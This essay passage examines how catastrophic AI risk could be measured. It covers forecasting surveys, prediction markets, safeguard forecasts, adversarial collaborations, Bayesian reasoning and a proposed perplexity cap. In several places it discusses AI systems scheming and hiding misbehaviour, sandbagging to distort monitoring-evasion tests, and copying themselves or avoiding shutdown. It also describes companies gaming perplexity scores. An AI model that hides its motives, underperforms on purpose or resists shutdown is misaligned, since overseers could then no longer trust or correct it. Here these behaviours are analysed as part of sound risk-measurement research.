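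For dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring instead of scoring forecasts against outcomes. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They earned more if those predictions were accurate, on the theory that careful people reasoning from the same evidence will reach similar forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list such measures among several ways to identify skilled forecasters when a question will take years to settle.

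The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, compared with 12% among all AI experts, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's views rather than from foresight.

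The newer panel has tried a related substitute, which led to an error in its first report. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the answers should differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. That expert should answer the institute's question with 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

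The institute corrected its wording. Its researchers defended the question because forecasts can be scored against a future vote, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how rapid progress was. They also pointed out that the error did not affect the report's main findings. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody knows which question forecasters were answering when they produced the 23% figure. The calculation of total risk therefore still lacks a probability of rapid progress.

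Small changes in answer format can matter even more. In a survey linked to the tournament, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

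Splitting a risk into parts can push the estimates up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously, saw how the group answered and then revised their answers. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if the world carries on as usual. The study's summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, defines catastrophic as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other outcomes. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be over 85%. They surely overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, but a reader who saw only the separate figures could easily overestimate the total.

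### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics think governments should ignore these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgment, but the AI experts in the tournament disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

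Some researchers argue that a good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge rare risks, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better under a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a higher probability.

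Those numbers are so large because the questions mix rare events with common ones. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Researchers could therefore learn who exaggerates rare risks in general, but they couldn't be sure that someone with a good record on earthquakes and bank failures, for example, would also judge AI well.

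Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument, separate from the mathematics, that a democratic government needs reasons it can explain before it restricts people's freedom, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. They do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which can be checked against what happens. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel.

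Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that the alternative to numbers is vague language, which people interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and claim that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk. Both statements imply some estimate. One of their readers objected that if nobody can know the risk, nobody can confidently reject restrictions either. They answer that those who want to limit freedom bear the burden of proof, which is a political principle rather than a finding about the risk.

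Hickman also values changes in a forecast more than its level. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and about 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded 13 days later, while some commentators were still dismissing the idea. But invasions are a familiar kind of event, and forecasters had daily news about this one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little evidence that good about extinction, so a change in the average forecast might mostly reflect forecasters' mood.

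Contradictions are easier to find in beliefs stated as numbers than in beliefs stated with words such as "negligible". Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million and a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic claimed.

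The critique casts more doubt on the level of a forecast than on comparisons between one person's forecasts. If a forecaster exaggerates every risk fivefold, their forecasts will still fall by a third when the risk they perceive falls by a third. But if the exaggeration varies with the news, the comparison is unreliable too.

### Why a market would not settle it

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens, and people read its price as the event's probability. Traders with a better estimate can profit from correcting a bad price. These markets work poorly for catastrophes. People who bet on disaster would collect when money might be worthless or nobody could pay, so they would offer too little and the price would understate the risk.

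People betting against disaster have the opposite problem, because their money is tied up for decades. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2050, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 2%. The other side of the contract pays $1 in 24 years if there is no such catastrophe. At an interest rate of 4%, the sceptic would value that side at about 38 cents today, and would do better with a savings account unless the price of a bet on disaster rose above 62 cents. Unless the market paid interest on the stakes, the price could therefore stay anywhere up to 62 cents even if every trader thought the risk was 2%.

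Few people would trade a contract on catastrophic AI risk that settles in 2050, so a small sum could move its price. A company that wanted to appear safe could move the price to a reassuring level for less than the cost of an advertisement, and a campaigner could move it to an alarming one. In a busy market, other traders would profit from correcting the price, but here they would have to wait until 2050 to do so.

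Metaculus avoids some of these problems by asking for forecasts without bets. In 2022 its users' combined forecast was 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10% by 2100, and 1.9% for extinction. Both figures were between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. Anyone can forecast on the site, so the group of forecasters can change from year to year.

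Markets are more useful for events that come soon and are easy to verify, such as whether a regulator will report a serious AI incident next year. Even then, the question has to be worded exactly. Wave 9 members gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, but the order did not count because the models had already been released.

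### What safeguards are worth

Forecasts can also estimate how much a safety measure would achieve. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 leading generalist forecasters, about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then asked how the answer would change under various assumptions:

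| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, developers protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights of the most advanced ones private, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts judged that these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The reduction of 0.85 percentage points is equivalent to at least 850 fewer expected deaths in that year. A government that trusted the forecast could compare that figure with the cost of the measures.

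Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts reliably predicted their later views, the experts should then have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

The institute did not ask the same people again. When Parry and colleagues later asked their 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median forecast was still 0.3%. These forecasters may have been less worried from the start. Or people may find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than after it has happened. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate the effect of each new capability.

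After seeing the results of the laboratory trial, 65 of the forecasters estimated the risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The new estimates were closer together than the earlier ones, but the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have followed the group. They also said in advance how a repeat of the trial would change their estimates. Their median would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

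A public measure could combine such forecasts with regular checks on whether their assumptions hold. The assumptions behind the 0.4% figure do not hold, because testers still find universal jailbreaks and capable open-weight models are freely available. People who distrust the percentages could still check for themselves whether jailbreaks had become rare and DNA screening had become law.

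## Whether opposing camps could accept the same measure

A public measure of catastrophic AI risk would be most convincing if people who disagree about AI accepted it before they knew whether it would rise or fall. Whether they would accept it depends on what each of them would count as evidence that the risk is falling. Two people can agree, for example, that testers still find universal jailbreaks and draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

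### Four camps

Some people expect AI systems to take control from humans within years. The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research, and in one of the two endings the resulting systems kill almost everyone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main rival view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be gradual because people and institutions change slowly. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but did not assume that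 this would lead to superintelligence. They also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Developers do not fully belong to either camp. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

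Governments have mostly written deaths, injuries and dollars into their incident laws, because officials can verify these and defend them in court. Their security agencies may think differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) describes a project to survey national security professionals, which started from the complaint that security leaders and AI researchers lack shared terms for discussing these risks.

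The table is a rough guide to how each camp would probably react to the measures, and individuals in every camp will differ.

| Camp | Good news | Measures it distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Expects takeover soon | Slower growth in capability; outside investigators who search thoroughly and find no hidden misbehaviour | Quiet records, good behaviour in tests, companies' ratings of themselves |
| Expects institutions to set the pace | Faster repair of software flaws, fewer harms in ordinary use, institutions that cope with failures | Probabilities of extinction, test scores with no link to real work |
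| Developers | Progress on a measure that binds their rivals equally | Counts that punish disclosure, figures that reveal commercial secrets |
| Governments | Fewer serious incidents under a legal definition | Anything officials cannot verify or explain to voters |

The first two camps already agree on more than the table shows. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Narayanan, Kapoor and others published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worth having. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI out of public view. They expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some mundane tasks, so high test scores alone would not settle their dispute.

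The statement covers which information somebody should collect, and the two sides could sign it without agreeing on what the information would mean.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

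At the start of the project, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. The groups remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

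Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of someone in the dispute, and focused on those that events would settle by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would take some comfort if AI progressed for years without such a finding. Yet for the median pair of participants, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

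Invented numbers help to explain why even a good crux does so little:

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, as seen today | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that testers find the abilities by 2030 | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 22% | 0.3% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 12% | 0.05% |

Neither person expects, on average, to change their own estimate. The worried participant's two possible future estimates average out to 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12%, which is the 20% they started with, and the sceptic's also average out to their starting estimate. Each therefore expects any narrowing of the gap to come from the other. The sceptic expects the gap to shrink from 19.9 points to 13.9 on average, while the worried participant expects it to shrink only to 19.75. If testers do find the abilities, both people become more worried and the gap grows to 21.7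 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues add that no single question is likely to reconcile people who disagree this much, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

The wording of the crux also matters. In METR's 2026 assessment, agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not resist a determined effort to shut it down. A worried participant might count that as a yes and a sceptic as a no, unless they had agreed beforehand whether a yes required the ability to avoid shutdown.

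The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions concerned alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups. Whether their peers would change their minds did matter to both, so a measure may persuade people partly through the reactions of those they respect.

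Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. No indicator due by 2030 could directly test the later date.

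The study was small, and its participants did their work in spring 2023, before AI agents were widely used. Some of them may have changed their views a lot since then. Rosenberg and colleagues will be able to check the answers to the 2030 questions, but they leave open how much accuracy on those should count in favour of anyone's estimate for 2100.

### One quiet year, two conclusions

A year without serious incidents would reassure many sceptics, while someone who fears scheming might wonder whether the models had learned to hide. It is tempting to think that one of them must be reasoning badly. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows that both can be right to react as they do:

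P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(evidence)

Suppose there are only three possibilities, and that both people accept the same invented figures for each:

| Possible state of AI systems | Chance of a quiet year | Risk of a later catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 10% | 2% |
| Scheming and hiding it | 90% | 30% |

Careless systems cause visible accidents, so a quiet year is strong evidence against them. It isn't evidence against schemers, because they avoid visible accidents too. The optimist and the pessimist differ only in what they believed beforehand. The optimist gave the three possibilities 70%, 29% and 1%, and the pessimist gave them 10%, 50% and 40%.

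After a quiet year, the optimist's probability that the systems are safe rises from 70% to 93%, and the pessimist's probability that they are scheming rises from 40% to 75%. Multiplying each possibility by its risk gives the overall estimates:

| Estimated risk of catastrophe | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the quiet year | 0.95% | 13% |
| After the quiet year | 0.71% | 23% |
| After a thorough search also finds nothing | 0.28% | 14% |

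The last row adds a second piece of evidence, which is that outside investigators search the companies' records, test the models' motives and find nothing alarming. Suppose that, after a quiet year, the chance of this result is 90% if the systems are safe, 50% if they are careless and 20% if they are scheming. Both estimates now fall, but the pessimist's only returns to near where it began.

The search has this effect because a clean result becomes less likely at each step from the safest possibility to the most dangerous. Whenever that holds, good news lowers everyone's estimate of the risk, or at worst leaves it unchanged, whatever they believed beforehand. A quiet year doesn't meet this condition because the most dangerous systems are also the most likely to produce one. People who want a shared measure therefore only have to agree on which possibilities make good news more likely, which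 is much easier than agreeing on how likely catastrophe is or on the exact chances in the table.

Opposing camps won't always be able to accept the same measure. A pessimist who thinks a capable schemer would fool any investigator will reject the assumption that a search is less likely to find nothing if the models are scheming. Investigators could test that belief by training a model to hide a bad motive and checking whether a separate team can find it. For both sides, the success rate from such exercises would be a better entry in the table than intuition.

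### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure that avoids questions about motives altogether. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes the idea as a shared metric for the whole industry. The metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The text consists of N tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers reduce during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

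Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

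OpenAI also published its own record, even though this lets competitors see more clearly where it stands. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart, and that scores then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used a small amount of test text.

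Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

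Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave similarly, which is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

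Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its score worse, and so stay under the limit, with almost no loss of capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter "z" has infinite perplexity on normal text but could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would also work. If one token in 300 contains a "z", and the model gives those tokens a trillionth of the probability it should, the average loss rises by ln(10¹²)/300, or about 0.09, and perplexity rises by about 10%.

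Honest companies can also get scores that aren't comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently. Two models that predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,600, will have perplexities of 7.4 and 8.7 if the first divides it into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,200. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the companies.

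The third drawback is the most serious for anyone using perplexity to reduce risk. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Perplexity could therefore stop improving while the models became more dangerous.

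Larsen and colleagues worry about a different side effect, which is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a rival stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could quickly jump back towards its old path. They still support the proposal as one part of a slowdown, provided that a reasonable third party decides who has complied. Pachocki does not name such a party in the proposal.

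### Why capability is easier to agree on

Within two weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and prominent members of the camp that fears AI takeover had all accepted perplexity as useful, though none thought it sufficient. No measure of alignment has won such wide support so quickly. The main reason is that perplexity is calculated, so nobody has to judge whether a model deceived its user or only made a mistake, and two laboratories with the same model and text should get the same answer. It also changes before any harm occurs. Larsen and colleagues consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe.

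Accepting the number also doesn't require either camp to concede anything about the risk. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree that a model predicts text better than last year's, though they would disagree about what follows from that.

Perplexity alone can't show that risk is falling, because it measures only what systems can do. If perplexity stopped falling, people who fear an AI takeover would be pleased, because they would have more time. Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to care, since they expect institutions to determine how much of a model's ability is used in practice.

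Disagreement also returns when somebody has to choose the limit. Pachocki himself lists among the measure's weaknesses that it is far removed from practical tests and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. These gaps don't much trouble Larsen and colleagues, because they already want companies to slow down. A sceptic who sees no need to slow down yet would consider the gaps a good reason to refuse a limit.

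The safety half of the proposal, a milestone for understanding and monitoring AI, has no agreed definition. Kaplan suggests tracking three more quantities alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to a measure of danger, but it is also the one a scheming model would have most reason to distort by deliberately doing badly.

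### A clock, an index or a dashboard

If no single measure is enough, someone has to decide how to combine several. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the Doomsday Clock to express its judgement about global catastrophe since 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight largely because it looked right on the magazine's cover. A board of experts now sets the time each year, and in January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet.

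The clock is easy to understand and gets worldwide news coverage, but it measures change poorly. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 it stayed at seven minutes to midnight, because the crisis was over before anyone could reset it. In 1963 the *Bulletin* moved it back to twelve. It also combines nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI, so deterioration in one can mask improvement in another. A minute doesn't correspond to any amount of probability. An AI version would have the same faults, and sceptics would ask who had chosen the board.

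An index with published weights is more transparent, because anyone can recalculate it. But whoever chooses the weights can also determine the result. In this invented example, each indicator stood at 100 last year, and higher figures are worse:

| Indicator | This year | Optimist's weight | Pessimist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best internal models | 150 | 20% | 70% |
| Severe misbehaviour in sampled sessions | 60 | 50% | 15% |
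| Jailbreaks found per month of expert effort | 70 | 30% | 15% |
| Index | | 81 | 124.5 |

The optimist's index falls by 19% and the pessimist's rises by about 25%, although both accept the same figures. They weight the figures differently because they disagree about where catastrophes come from.

The choice of scale is also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature do. Going from GPT-4o to o1 was a 12% increase on the scores that Kaplan cites, but almost no change in pretraining loss. An index based on those scores would show clear progress while one based on pretraining loss would show almost none, and if Lewis is right, neither would be using the true units.

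A dashboard presents the indicators side by side without combining them into a total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a small one, covering how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* supports using a dashboard, since it favors several imperfect signals over any one definitive metric.

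Opposing camps could accept a dashboard most easily, because each can keep its own view of how much each figure matters. But each camp can then quote only the figures it likes, as either could with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview.

### Writing down the readings first

A dashboard is harder to quote selectively if people have already said how they would react to each result. In a famous precedent, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that raw materials would become cheaper as the world's population grew. They agreed to track the price of $1,000 worth of five metals over ten years. All five fell in price after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

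The bet ended as agreed, but Ehrlich did not change his mind about population growth. Neither man had promised to change his view if he lost. Metal prices were also a weak guide to the larger question, and later researchers found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century.

People who disagree about AI could avoid the first mistake by recording what they would conclude, and what they would then support. Using METR's question about whether rogue agents could survive a high-priority shutdown effort, with invented estimates, an entry might look like this:

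| Result at the end of 2028 | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| "No" in every assessment, while capability keeps rising | Lowers estimate from 20% to 12%; accepts lighter rules on releases | Stays at 0.1% |
| "Plausibly" in any assessment | Raises estimate to 22% | Raises estimate to 1%; supports compulsory limits on internal use |

The policies in the table may matter more than the percentages. After a bad result, the sceptic's estimate would still be far below the worried participant's, but both would now support the same law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly advises governments to set explicit triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI that autonomously completes software projects lasting several weeks or AI that automates more than half of AI research. It also warns that people who accept the same forecast can still choose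 differently because they have different aims and tolerate different risks.

Triggers need precise wording. The agents in METR's assessment completed software projects worth days or weeks of expert work, but whether this met the trigger for software projects depends on how much human checking "autonomously" allows. An entry should therefore specify the judge, the evidence and the date, along with a rule for replacing any test that has become too easy for models. It should also specify what happens if a company withdraws or withholds data, since otherwise that would be the easiest way to avoid a bad result.

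The measures would need a custodian to keep the secret test material, publish results on fixed dates and log every change of method. To measure perplexity, the custodian would need fresh text that no model could have seen in training. It would also need people who can detect gaming. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read a company's training methods and data, and further train a model they find suspicious to bring out abilities the company may have hidden.

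Every obvious candidate for judging whether risk is falling has a possible bias. Companies would be judging themselves, the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules, and some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A government may want its own country's developers to win. One solution is a panel chosen as in commercial arbitration, where each party appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third. The camp that fears takeover and the camp that expects slow change could each name one member, and those two would choose the third. Funding the panel through a fixed levy on developers would make it harder for any one developer to pressure it.

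No one can sign such an agreement for a whole camp, because none has a leader or a list of members. Individuals can sign, as Kokotajlo and Narayanan did with their joint statement. Public commitments by a dozen well-known people from both sides would not bind anyone else, but they might influence others, since the adversarial collaboration found that participants cared a great deal about whether their peers changed their minds.
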